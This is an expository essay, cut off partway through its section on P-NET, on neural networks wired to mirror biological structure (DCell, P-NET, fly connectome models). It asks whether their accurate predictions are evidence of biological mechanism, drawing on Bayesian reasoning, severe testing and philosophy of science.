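# Neural networks built to mirror biological structure, and whether their predictions are evidence of mechanism

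## What it means to build biology into a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. In most networks, the designer chooses how many parts there are and the tuning determines what each one does, so no part is meant to represent a specific thing. Since the late 2010s, some biologists have built *structured networks*, in which the parts are named after parts of an organism and the connections are copied from biological records. A unit may represent a gene pathway (a group of genes that work together on one of the cell's jobs), a channel may represent a protein that binds to RNA, and a simulated cell may represent a single neuron in a wiring diagram of a brain. DCell, an early and influential structured network, predicts yeast growth from genes using units named after the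 cell's subsystems.

Neural networks built to mirror biology are appealing because their parts have biological names, so looking inside a trained network ought to show the biology. Whether it does depends on how these networks work, which is mostly the same way as ordinary neural networks.

### Units, weights and training

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Thapa, Kinali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*, write the output of one unit as

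σ(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + … + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's the weights and b the constant. The usual choice for σ today replaces a negative sum by zero and leaves a positive one alone. Collect the weights of a whole layer in a table W, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit, and the layer's work fits on one line: a′ = σ(Wa + b), where a holds the outputs of the layer before.

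*Training* starts from more or less arbitrary weights. The computer measures the network's error on the examples (the *loss*), works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. A network with enough weights can match its examples by fitting chance patterns in them. This is a particular risk in molecular biology because, as Thapa and colleagues point out, a study typically measures far more quantities in each sample than it has samples.

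Modellers therefore report *held-out accuracy*, which is how well the trained network predicts data of the same kind that was left out of training. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2024) followed this usual practice in *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model*, which describes a network built to find the places where cells cut and rejoin RNA. They fitted the weights on one set of genes, used a second set to decide when to change the training settings, and kept a third for the final score. They left a small gap in the data to stop genes from overlapping between sets.

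A network's *architecture* is the part that training does not change, including which units exist, how they connect, and which weights are shared or forbidden. It matters because many different functions can fit the same examples equally well, and architecture influences which one the network learns. Anything that favors some of these functions over others is called an *inductive bias*. For example, the convolutional network, long a standard tool for images, slides a small grid of weights, say three by three, across the picture and applies the same nine weights at every position. This design assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so that an edge in the top left corner counts as an edge in the bottom right. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a layer of 10,000 units that each looked at every pixel would need 100 million weights, while the sliding grid needs nine.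 The assumption suits photographs but would be a poor one for a spreadsheet in which the first column is a patient's age and the second a blood count.

Biological wiring is an inductive bias in this sense. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of 86 papers, groups it with convolution. A network with restricted wiring can represent fewer functions than a fully connected one. The hope is that the remaining functions are the biologically sensible ones.

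### Four ways of building in structure

The commonest device is to forbid connections. The designer writes the weights of a layer as

W = M ⊙ V

where V is a table of trainable numbers, M is a table of ones and zeros of the same shape, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. M is the *mask*. Take an invented cell with three genes, A, B and C, and a database that lists two pathways: DNA repair, with genes A and B, and transport, with genes B and C. The repair row of the mask is then (1, 1, 0) and the transport row (0, 1, 1). The repair unit can draw on A and B in whatever proportion training finds useful, and C can never reach it. Training cannot undo the ban, because the slope of the error with respect to V is M ⊙ (the slope with respect to W), which is zero wherever the mask is zero.

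Real masks are larger but no more complicated. *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* describes P-NET, a network for cancer data in which each gene unit receives three inputs (the gene's mutations, extra copies and lost copies) and five further layers follow the hierarchy of pathways and processes in Reactome, a public database. Some masks constrain less of the network. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (2026) reports on networks of labelled brain regions in which only 14 visual units received the stimulus and only 27 units in another group of regions drove the response. These masks restricted only where signals entered and left, so although every unit had a biological name, most of the wiring, which connected the regions to each other, was open to training.

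Instead of removing weights, a designer can make many connections share one. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this with a wiring diagram of part of the fruit fly's brain. The strength of a connection in their model amounts to

w = s · n · α

where n is the number of synapses (points of contact between two neurons) in the wiring diagram, α is the strength of a single synapse, and s is a sign. All pairs of neurons with the same sending and receiving cell types have the same α. Five synapses from a cell of the type Mi1 onto a cell of the type T4 therefore count for exactly half as much as ten synapses between another such pair, while five synapses from a different type onto T4 may count for more or less. The model has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections, and sharing brings the quantities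 left to train down to 734. It's the convolutional idea again, with the fly's repeating columns of cells in place of pixels. The price is an assumption that cells of one type are interchangeable, which real cells are only approximately.

The s in that formula represents whether a neuron excites or inhibits its target. Lappalainen and colleagues set it to plus or minus based on data about which chemical transmitters and receptors the cells produce. Training can make an inhibitory connection weak or strong but cannot turn it into an excitatory one. Without such a rule, a network could swap excitation for inhibition at one stage and compensate at the next, with no loss of accuracy. Some pathway-based networks use a cruder rule that allows only positive weights.

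The last device forces information through a narrow layer with labels on it. In the RNA model of Gupta and colleagues, 79 channels each stand for one RNA-binding protein and hold estimates of where along the RNA that protein attaches. The later stages, which predict where the cell will cut, have to work from these channels and from a separate score for likely cutting sites. They never receive the RNA sequence itself. That alone would not be enough. If the channels carried sufficient detail, the later stages could piece the sequence back together and learn any rule whatever from it, and the protein names would be decoration. So the model allows each channel a nonzero value at no more than 0.18% of positions on average. Gupta and colleagues bound what can get through:

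bits per letter ≤ N · [H(δ) + δη]

Here N is the number of channels, δ is the fraction of positions with a nonzero value, H(δ) is the information in knowing whether a position has a nonzero value, and η is the information in that value. With 79 channels, 0.18% of positions nonzero and 2.8 bits per nonzero value, the ceiling is about 1.9 bits per position, compared with the 2 bits that a choice among four RNA letters can carry.

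That margin is slim in theory, but the layer is tighter in practice. When Gupta and colleagues trained a separate network to recover the sequence from the channels of one such model, it got 59% of the letters right, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four letters. A good deal of the sequence therefore still comes through. Some of this is legitimate, since a protein's binding site does reveal the letters it binds to. The rest is a concern because it may be *leakage*, which is information that passes through a labelled part of a model but is not what the label says. A narrow layer leaves less room for leakage but does not rule it out.

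### The network's mechanism and the organism's

A *mechanism* consists of the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour to be explained. "The model's mechanism" can mean either how the trained network computes its answer, which is a fact about software, or the biological mechanism that the model is meant to represent, which is a claim about cells. A researcher can investigate the network's mechanism completely on a computer, by inspecting every weight and switching off units, but this work does not provide any observations of the organism.

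The invented cell with genes A, B and C shows how a correct conclusion about the network can lead to a false one about the cell. Suppose that gene B affects the cell's growth through an undiscovered process, which is therefore missing from the database. Gene B still helps to predict growth, so the trained network will use it, but the mask lets its signal pass only through the repair and transport units. If most of the signal happens to pass through the repair unit, a researcher who switches off that unit will see the accuracy fall and correctly conclude that the network relies on it. If the researcher then concludes that DNA repair controls the cell's growth, that conclusion is false, even though no step in the analysis of the network was mistaken.

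Thapa and colleagues raise this case. They note that the labels play no part in training and that a typical gene belongs to many gene sets, so its signal may take any of several routes more or less by chance. They advise readers to treat the pathways that such networks pick out as "suggestions rather than detection". This advice seems right for any structured network whose labelled units nobody has checked against what they are supposed to represent.

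### Interpretation after training

The main alternative to building biology into a network is to train a large general-purpose model without it and look for the biology afterwards. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a recent example, a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA with no units reserved for genes or proteins. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* examined what the model had learned using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that rewrites the activity inside a model as a combination of many "features", only a few of them active at once. Researchers then name each feature after the stretches of DNA that switch it on. One feature responded to prophages, the DNA of viruses that have lodged themselves in bacterial genomes. This approach doesn't depend on a complete database of pathways, but the names need checking here too.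 When Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tried the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes, it marked the prophages cleanly in some and gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. The gap between network and organism also remains. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, describe the ambition as "studying the model to study the biology", but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) cautions that the relation between such features and causal biological mechanisms still needs grounding in experiments.

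### Two kinds of "biologically informed" network

The names in this literature are confusing. "Biologically informed neural network", or BINN, often means a network with a mask taken from gene pathways. Selby and colleagues use it that way, with "visible neural network" as the narrower term. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) also use it that way in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, where they predict the flowering time of maize. *Pathway network* is a less ambiguous name for a network whose connections follow a database of gene functions or pathways.

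The same label also belongs to a quite different method. Lagergren, Nardini and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically-informed neural networks guide mechanistic modeling from sparse experimental data*, studied how cells in a dish fill in a scratch, and assumed that the density of cells u obeys an equation of the form

∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x (D ∂u/∂x) + G u

where D describes how readily the cells spread and G how fast they multiply. Separate networks represent u, D and G. Training minimises a sum of three penalties: one for missing the data, one for violating the equation, and one for biologically implausible values. Lavery, Cochrane and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks*, still use the name in this sense, for networks in which every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next. There is no mask and no unit named after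 a gene. The biology enters through the equation and the penalties, so evidence about one kind of BINN says little about the other.

For pathway networks, and structured networks generally, the argument that predictions are evidence of mechanism rests on the wiring. Ideker Lab, which made DCell, proposes in *VISABLE MACHINE LEARNING* to couple a model's structure to that of the biological system, so that the model will identify the mechanisms behind its predictions as well as make them. The argument is that if a network has an organism's parts and wiring built into it, and accurately predicts the organism's behaviour on held-out data, then it probably produces its predictions in the same way that the organism produces the behaviour.

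## The argument from accurate prediction to mechanism

Put that briefly, the argument hides the step that carries most of the weight. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Each labelled part of the network stands for a real part of the organism, and the connections between the labelled parts follow the organism's own.
2. The network can get from its inputs to its prediction only through those parts.
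3. After training, the network predicts the organism's behaviour accurately on held-out data.
4. A network with these parts and this wiring would be unlikely to predict so accurately unless each part did roughly what its real counterpart does.

The conclusion is that the parts of the trained network probably do in the model what their counterparts do in the organism.

The conclusion does not follow without the last premise, because a network could have the right parts, the right wiring and excellent accuracy, and still divide the work among its parts in a way that no cell does. The premise is attractive because restricted wiring rules out many functions that a fully connected network could learn. Even if the network still predicts well, however, the premise depends on two separate assumptions, either of which may be false. The first is that the organism's own way of working is among the functions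 that remain, and the second is that training has found it.

Because of the premise about labelled parts, the argument doesn't apply to every accurate network. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give the example of networks that accurately predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence. Nobody supposes that the layers of these networks correspond to the ribosome, which builds the protein, or to the physical forces that fold it. In a structured network, each part at least has a proposed biological counterpart.

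### What the argument might establish

People can use the argument to support three different conclusions, which need different evidence.

The first claim is that the wiring is right. A structured network cannot discover its own wiring, because the designer sets the mask or the synapse counts and training does not change them. High accuracy shows that the wiring is good enough for the task. Showing that it is better than some other wiring requires training a network with the other wiring too, which is the purpose of a randomised-structure control. Training can push a permitted weight close to zero, which may hint that a connection in the database contributes nothing.

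Alternatively, a modeller may take the wiring as given and conclude that the learned values, and the activity they produce in each simulated neuron, are right. Lappalainen and colleagues did not build either into their fly model, so a match with the real fly would be a new finding. An experimenter can also check the claim piece by piece, for instance by recording from a neuron of a given type.

The most ambitious conclusion is that a newly inferred part or role is real. Suppose a pathway network gives a large weight to a pathway not previously linked to a disease, or a spare, unnamed channel in an RNA model comes to respond to a pattern that resembles the binding site of an unknown protein. The whole model's accuracy is poor evidence for either discovery, because the model might be nearly as accurate without the new part. An ablation, which removes the part and measures the drop in accuracy,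 would show whether the network depends on it, but laboratory experiments are needed to test whether the part or role exists in the organism.

### How much accuracy should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the last premise of the argument precise. Let H be the hypothesis that the model's structure is right, and E the evidence. In its odds form the rule is

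P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds on H after the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket, the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network's structure has a 0.5 probability of being right, which is odds of 1. Suppose also that a network with the true structure would reach high held-out accuracy with probability 0.90, and one with a false structure would reach it with probability 0.85. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so high accuracy raises the probability that the structure is right only from 0.5 to 1.06/2.06, or about 0.51.

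Now suppose the modellers compare an internal part of the network with an *intermediate measurement*, an independent measurement of the real thing that part represents. For example, they might compare a channel for an RNA-binding protein with laboratory data on where that protein binds. If a model with the true structure would match the measurement with probability 0.7, and a model with a false structure with probability 0.1, the ratio is 7, and a match raises the probability that the model's structure is true from 0.5 to 0.875. The true model is less likely to pass this test than the accuracy test (0.7 against 0.90), but a match is far more informative because a false model would usually fail. It would take about 34 independent accuracy results to raise the probability as far as this one match, and scores on several held-out sets of the same kind of data are far from independent.

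Poor accuracy is stronger evidence against a structure than good accuracy is for it. On the same numbers, an inaccurate network would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.40, a bigger change than an accurate one would bring.

Values as close as 0.90 and 0.85 are probably realistic for flexible networks. Held-out data resemble the training data, so any function that follows the relation between inputs and outputs over that range will score well. The more adjustable weights a network has, the more easily it can represent such a function even when its parts are wrong. P(E | not H) then rises towards P(E | H), and their ratio falls towards one.

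Cao and Yamins describe an ordinary seven-layer network that other researchers trained to reproduce the output of a simulated cortical neuron from its inputs. The simulation is detailed, tracking electrical currents through the cell's many compartments, and the network performed very well on held-out data. But the cell does not have seven subsystems in a row, and the network's units do not correspond to molecules or groups of molecules in it. Nautilus reports a more worrying result from the neuroscientists Engel and Genkin, who in 2020 fitted flexible models to artificial data from systems whose inner workings they knew. The models that predicted best were sometimes the furthest from the system that had generated the data. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a network trained on simulated orbits that could predict the movements of planets without having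 learned the laws that govern them.

None of those networks had biological wiring, so a defender of structured networks can fairly reply that a strict mask makes false structures much less likely to succeed. If the mask lowered their chance of high accuracy from 0.85 to 0.2, the same success would raise the probability that the structure is true from 0.5 to 0.82. But this reply turns the last premise into a factual claim about how often networks with wrong wiring succeed, which modellers can test by training such networks.

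They also have to choose the wrong wirings with care. The denominator of the ratio covers every way in which H could be false:

P(E | not H) = P(E | R₁) P(R₁ | not H) + P(E | R₂) P(R₂ | not H) + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rival structures. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo objects to tests that compare a hypothesis with one convenient rival and stop there. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, takes an example about swans. One white swan is infinitely better evidence for "90% of swans are white" than for "all swans are black", because it is impossible on the second hypothesis. But it does little to rule out the possibility that 30% or 60% of swans are white.

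Leaving out a rival can likewise make a network's wiring look more probable than it is. Suppose a pathway network would reach high accuracy with probability 0.9 if its wiring were true, and with probability 0.1 if the only rival, a random wiring, were true. If the two start out equally likely, high accuracy raises the probability of the pathway wiring to 0.9. Now add a third candidate that nobody has tried, such as a wiring that groups genes by when they are active, and suppose it would also make high accuracy 0.9 probable. If all three start out equally likely, the probability of the pathway wiring rises only to 0.47. Mayo accepts that this is a problem for tests that compare two hypotheses and not for Bayesian reasoning in general, but anyone who uses Bayes' theorem properly still has to think of the rivals.

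### Four ways for the argument to fail

*Rival structures predict as well.* The example with the third wiring illustrates this failure. The accuracy gives no reason to prefer the wiring to its rivals, which undermines the conclusion that the wiring is right, even if it is.

*The right structure can allow several settings.* In the invented cell from the previous section, gene B feeds both the repair unit and the transport unit. Suppose that only B varies in the data, and that each unit of B adds 3 units of growth. Training can send all 3 through repair, all 3 through transport, or split them between the two. These settings all give the same predictions, so we cannot distinguish them by accuracy, however high it is. In technical terms, the two contributions are not *identifiable*, and the setting that training reaches may depend on the arbitrary starting weights.

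The second premise can be true of a network's connections even if its labelled parts carry information unrelated to their labels. In an RNA model, the later layers could then predict accurately from a signal that no protein provides in the cell.

*The interpretation repeats the labels that were built in.* If every unit is named after a pathway, any ranking of the units is a list of pathways, regardless of how the network works. The list may also look convincing by chance. Suppose 40 of the 100 pathways in a database have a published link to cancer. Ten pathways chosen at random would include four of these on average, and a researcher who looked them up would find papers that seemed to confirm the choice.

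A model can have several of these failures at once, and they need different remedies. Comparing many wirings does not fix leakage, and the contributions of repair and transport would be just as uncertain without any leakage.

### What a model needs in order to describe a mechanism

Philosophers of science were debating when a model explains, rather than merely predicts, well before anyone built a pathway network. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) gave an influential answer. They hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities and organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those parts.

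The design of a structured network provides only half of the mapping that Kaplan and Craver require, even though such networks seem well suited to their standard. Designers match the model's variables to biological components and specify which variables may depend on which others, but training determines the dependencies themselves. People who argue from prediction infer that these learned dependencies match causal relations among the components, because the variables match the components and the predictions are accurate. Kaplan and Craver's requirement does not justify that inference, because it specifies what must be true of an explanatory model but not how to find out whether it is true.

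Some philosophers reject the requirement that a model's parts map onto the parts of the mechanism. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) argues that the explanation neuroscientists draw from one mathematical model does not fit the mechanist framework. On this view, a simple model can explain something without a part-by-part mapping. Even if Ross is right, this view does not support the argument from prediction, which concludes that the model's parts do correspond to biological ones.

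Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* that predictive success and explanatory power can vary independently. Ptolemy's system predicted where the planets would appear but did not explain their motion. A slide rule multiplies numbers, but hardly anyone multiplies that way in their head. Craver distinguishes *how-possibly* models, which describe parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, from *how-actually* models, which describe the ones that do. Between them are *how-plausibly* models, which are more or less consistent with what is known about the parts.

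Craver's main example is the model Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a neuron. Their equations predict the pulse's shape, its speed and much else. In the equations, the flow of sodium into the cell depends on a term m³h, which has a natural physical reading. Three particles must each be in position, with probability m, and a fourth, blocking particle must be out of the way, with probability h. Hodgkin and Huxley had something like this in mind, but they refused to infer it from the equations' fit to the data. They wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". They thought equations of a quite different form would have described their data equally well, and they had used two variables for sodium instead of one because that made the curves easier to fit.

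In Bayesian terms, Hodgkin and Huxley were putting the likelihood ratio at one. Biologists settled the matter decades later by isolating the proteins that let ions through the membrane and working out how they open and close. Some features of the equations turned out to correspond to features of these channels. Craver calls that partial match fortuitous, which may be too harsh, but the electrical recordings of 1952 could not have shown that it was more than luck. Cao and Yamins observe that once people agree to read the variables as subunits of the channels, all sides accept the model as mechanistic. The equations had not become more accurate in the meantime, but biologists had gained independent evidence about the parts.

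On Craver's scale, a structured network starts as a how-possibly model, or a how-plausibly model if its database is good. Its many labels do not move it any further along the scale. *Plausibility versus richness in mechanistic models* (2013) makes the general point that a model's level of detail is separate from the probability that it is correct, since a highly detailed model can be plainly wrong.

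Craver argues that mechanism matters in practice even when predictions are good, because a model of the mechanism shows what would happen if something changed, including changes that nobody has tried. To illustrate success without such a model, he cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end further from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could catch nothing, they kept following the rule. A network with high held-out accuracy could also have learned a rule without capturing the mechanism. This is why perturbation tests, in which an experimenter disturbs the same part of the model and the organism, are much more demanding than tests on held-out data.

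### A defence of trained networks, and a doubt about understanding them

Cao and Yamins give the most developed case for treating some neural networks as mechanistic models. They keep Kaplan and Craver's requirement and add two of their own. A model must be *runnable*, meaning that it takes the kind of input that the real system takes, including new examples, and produces the behaviour. The mapping from the model to an animal must also be no looser than the mapping that scientists need between two animals of the same species. No two monkeys have identical neurons, so researchers often predict a neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of neurons in another. Cao and Yamins allow the same for a model:

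response of neuron i to image x ≈ a₁m₁(x) + a₂m₂(x) + a₃m₃(x) + …

where the m's are the activities of units in one layer of the network and the a's are fitted constants.

Cao and Yamins apply this test to convolutional networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Although the training used no brain recordings, the late layers predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, and the middle layers were the best predictors of V4, an earlier stage. The published models explained about half of the variation in the inferior temporal responses. Cao and Yamins put the figure at about 87% after adjusting for how imperfectly one monkey's neurons predict another's, but that adjustment relied on unpublished data. They conclude that such a network can be a good, if imperfect, mechanistic model of rapid object recognition, at the level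 of firing rates.

This is a better argument than the one from output accuracy, because it rests on intermediate measurements. How much better it is depends on how often a network with the wrong organisation would pass the same test. Comparing two systems through a weighted sum of many units is a loose test, and Cao and Yamins themselves think it is somewhat too loose for several visual areas, since it can, for example, change the proportion of cells that respond to faces. They think the right standard is the strictest mapping that works between animals, and that linear sums are the best available approximation to it.

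Their reference to firing rates also points to a difficulty for pathway networks. An electrode can record a neuron's firing rate, and a unit in a network can reasonably stand for that rate. It is much less clear what quantity in a cell the output of a unit called "DNA repair" stands for. It might be the amount of repair under way, the cell's capacity for repair, or the damage left over. Until the modellers choose one, the unit is mapped to the cell only by name, and its output cannot be compared with any intermediate measurement.

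Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, is more doubtful about what accurate networks offer. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) compares generations of models that relate the activity of neurons to movements or images. An early model of the motor cortex assumed that every neuron fires most for one preferred direction of movement, and that the preferred directions are evenly spread. The model is easy to picture because it just adds up the preferred directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire faster. Both assumptions are false, but researchers used the model for nearly three decades. Recurrent networks, in which signals loop back, have since outperformed its successors, but their users cannot say in advance, even roughly, how a change in firing will change the predicted movement. Chirimuuta concludes that accuracy trades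 off against understanding in this field, and will continue to even if researchers get better at analysing networks.

One of Chirimuuta's cases poses a particular problem for the argument from prediction. Researchers trained a convolutional network on the responses of retinal cells to flickering random dots, and it then predicted the cells' responses to natural scenes fairly well. This is a harder test than predicting ordinary held-out data, because the network was not trained on natural scenes. Yet according to Chirimuuta, the network was a mathematical tool for finding a function, and its units did not represent anything in the retina. If she is right, a network can predict responses even to a new kind of input without its parts corresponding to parts of the retina.

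Chirimuuta leaves aside networks meant to represent anatomy, so her criticism does not directly apply to structured networks. They also have some of the features she thinks made the old models intelligible, such as a diagram that people can visualise and explicit assumptions about the biology. But they still lack the simple proportional relation between input and output, and the function they learn in training is still hard to discern from their weights. More broadly, she thinks useful understanding often comes from false models, because reality is too complicated to grasp without distortion. Cao and Yamins, by contrast, want a good model's parameters to be values of real causal variables. The disagreement matters here because many people value structured networks for being interpretable. If Chirimuuta is right that a false model can provide understanding, then the ease of interpreting a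 network is not evidence that the interpretation is true.

### Severe tests

Mayo judges evidence by the severity of the test, not by the probability of the hypothesis. A claim passes a *severe* test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. With the invented numbers above, a false structure would fail the accuracy test only 15 times in 100, but would fail the intermediate measurement 90 times in 100. Mayo and the Bayesian would therefore both choose the measurement.

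Mayo and Bayesians disagree about how to treat searching. Imagine a team that tries 50 wrong pathway databases, each with an independent 5% chance of producing an inner unit that matches some measurement. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the team reports only the match, the result looks impressive, even though the search was very likely to produce one. Mayo argues that the usual Bayesian comparison of two hypotheses misses this because it depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, not on how the team arrived at the match. A Bayesian can reply that the evidence should be stated as "the best of 50 databases matched", which is unsurprising under any hypothesis. That reply seems right, but it works only if the team discloses the search.

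Psychologists have applied the same standard to neural networks as models of the mind. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* that it matters most for opaque models with many free parameters, which may solve a task in several ways. Mayo (2026) describes one of their examples in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. People and networks both learned to classify objects well from labelled examples, where the category depended on how the parts were arranged. When the experimenters kept the parts but swapped which were above and which below, people changed their classification and the networks did not. The networks had learned the parts, which were enough to classify the training examples correctly, so more examples of the same sort would not have exposed the difference.

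In a reply to Mayo's post, Bowers added the example of Centaur, a model of human behaviour that predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which people can repeat about seven digits, and it often recalled 256. A journal declined to publish the criticism, partly because Centaur's makers had acknowledged that it was not a theory. That is a reasonable defence of Centaur, but anyone who claims that a network's parts work like an organism's cannot use it.

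Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, object that a related article by Bowers's group would discard networks with some real ability to recognise objects in favour of toy models judged against a checklist of laboratory findings. For them, the most basic test is whether a model can do the task at all. They are right that a model which cannot recognise objects does not explain how people do it. But many differently organised networks pass this test, so passing it does not show which of them explains how people recognise objects.

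### Grading the evidence

Researchers who look for biology inside trained networks have begun to set out how much different findings are worth. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability of Biological AIs*, a 2026 forum post by the head of a research programme at BiodynAI, proposes six levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. Someone can decode a biological property from the model's inner activity.
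2. A feature inside the model has a coherent biological interpretation.
3. The feature adds information beyond simple baselines and known confounders.
4. Intervening on the feature changes what the model computes.
5. The result carries over to other data, models or species, or becomes a tool that works without the model.
6. The result predicts an unknown biological fact, and a later experiment confirms it.

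The scale is for models without built-in biology, in which it is an achievement to find a feature with a coherent interpretation. Every unit in a pathway network has a coherent biological name before training begins, so the network reaches the second level automatically, and reaching it means little. The third level is the first that such a network could fail to reach. A common way to interpret pathway networks is to switch off a unit and see whether accuracy falls. A fall is evidence at the fourth level, but only about the software.

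A model can correctly predict new facts about an organism's overall behaviour even if its internal parts are wrong, much as Ptolemy's system predicted future positions of the planets. A confirmed new prediction therefore supports a claim about a particular part only if the prediction concerns that part and a model with a different mechanism would probably have got it wrong.

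## Networks wired by gene pathways, and the same networks wired at random

Pathway networks are easier to test than most structured networks because each pathway is represented only as a list of genes. A researcher can replace each list with a random one of the same length, retrain the network and see whether accuracy falls. This *randomised-structure control* shows how often a network with the wrong wiring predicts as well as one with the right wiring, which is the most important thing to know when judging whether accurate predictions are evidence of mechanism.

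### DCell, a yeast cell in 2,526 parts

*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes DCell, a neural network built to predict how well baker's yeast grows when it lacks particular genes. Its wiring comes from the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue that assigns genes to the cell's components and processes and arranges these in a hierarchy, with narrow entries inside broader ones. Each of 2,526 entries has its own group of artificial neurons in the network, called a *subsystem*.

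The input has one number for each gene: 1 if the yeast strain lacks the gene and 0 if it has it. Most of the several million strains in the training data lack two genes, so nearly every number is 0. The signal then travels up the hierarchy. A subsystem receives the outputs of the subsystems directly below it, the numbers for any genes that the catalogue attaches to it directly, and nothing else. If I is the list of these incoming numbers, the outputs O of the subsystem's neurons (its *state*) are

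O = BatchNorm(tanh(WI + b))

W and b are the weights and constants of an ordinary layer. The function tanh maps each sum to a value between −1 and 1, and BatchNorm rescales each neuron's outputs to keep their average and spread about the same throughout training. The subsystem at the top represents the whole cell, and a weighted sum of its neurons gives the predicted growth.

Each subsystem has 20 neurons or 0.3 times its number of genes, whichever is larger, so one with 200 genes has 60. If strains lack at most two genes, a subsystem with 50 genes can face 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 different inputs, and 20 neurons with continuous outputs could easily give each input its own pattern. The layers above could then recover exactly which of the 50 genes the strain lacks. The subsystem's label would therefore limit which genes its neurons can respond to, but would barely limit the information they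 pass on about those genes.

Training minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ [ (gᵢ − yᵢ)² + α Σₜ (gᵢₜ − yᵢ)² ] + λ‖W‖²

where N is the number of strains, yᵢ is the measured growth of strain i, and gᵢ is the prediction from the top of the hierarchy. The term gᵢₜ is a separate prediction of growth from the neurons of subsystem t alone, and the inner sum covers every subsystem except the top one. The last term discourages large weights.

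The inner sum makes every subsystem predict the growth of the whole cell by itself. In a deep network, corrections that start at the top can become too faint to train the bottom, so this term gives each bank its own correction. With α at 0.3 and 2,525 subsystems below the top, these extra errors together count for about 750 times as much as the error at the top, if all the errors are of similar size.

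The loss also affects what a subsystem's state can mean, because growth is the only measurement in the formula. Training never compares the state with anything measured in that subsystem, such as the amount of unrepaired DNA. The bank called DNA repair therefore learns to predict growth from repair genes rather than to track repair. Yeast with a faulty repair gene often grows normally until something damages its DNA, and training does not push the bank's state to reflect a fault that leaves growth normal.

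To rank the subsystems, Ma and colleagues devised a score, the *relative local improvement in predictive power*. They fitted two linear models of growth, one to the subsystem's own neurons and one to the neurons of the subsystems directly below it. If the two models' predictions correlate with measured growth at ρ and ρ′ respectively, the score is essentially

(ρ − ρ′) / ρ′

A subsystem's state is a function of its inputs, so it cannot contain information that they don't. A positive score means that the subsystem has combined the states below it, or added genes of its own, in a way that makes growth easier to predict with a linear model. About a fifth of the subsystems (484) accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth. Some subsystems behaved like logic gates, for example changing state only when two subsystems below them both changed. The paper also analyses a newly proposed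 DNA-repair subsystem. It is reprinted in *Systematic interrogations of biological functions*, a thesis by one of DCell's makers (Fong, 2023).

Ma and colleagues write that the mechanisms suggested by these simulations "can be validated", and DCell does yield claims specific enough to test. But the ranking score and the logic gates do not test them, because both come from growth data and the network's own states. A test would require measuring the subsystem itself in many of the same strains.

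*How a Yeast Cell Helps Crack Open the “Black Box” Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Buschman, 2018), a university news release, describes one check of DCell's wiring. The team deliberately attached ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, to apoptosis, a process by which cells kill themselves, and DCell could no longer predict growth. So the wiring can affect accuracy, at least in that part of the hierarchy. But this was one gross error in a part of the cell on which growth depends heavily, and it doesn't show how well DCell would do with subtler mistakes.

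### P-NET and knowledge-primed networks

*Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) describes P-NET, a network of 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways. It was trained on genetic data from 1,013 people with prostate cancer, instead of yeast strains, to tell metastatic tumours from primary ones. After training, a method called DeepLIFT gives each unit an importance score. It compares the unit's output with its output for a reference input, and calculates how much of the change in the prediction passed through that unit.

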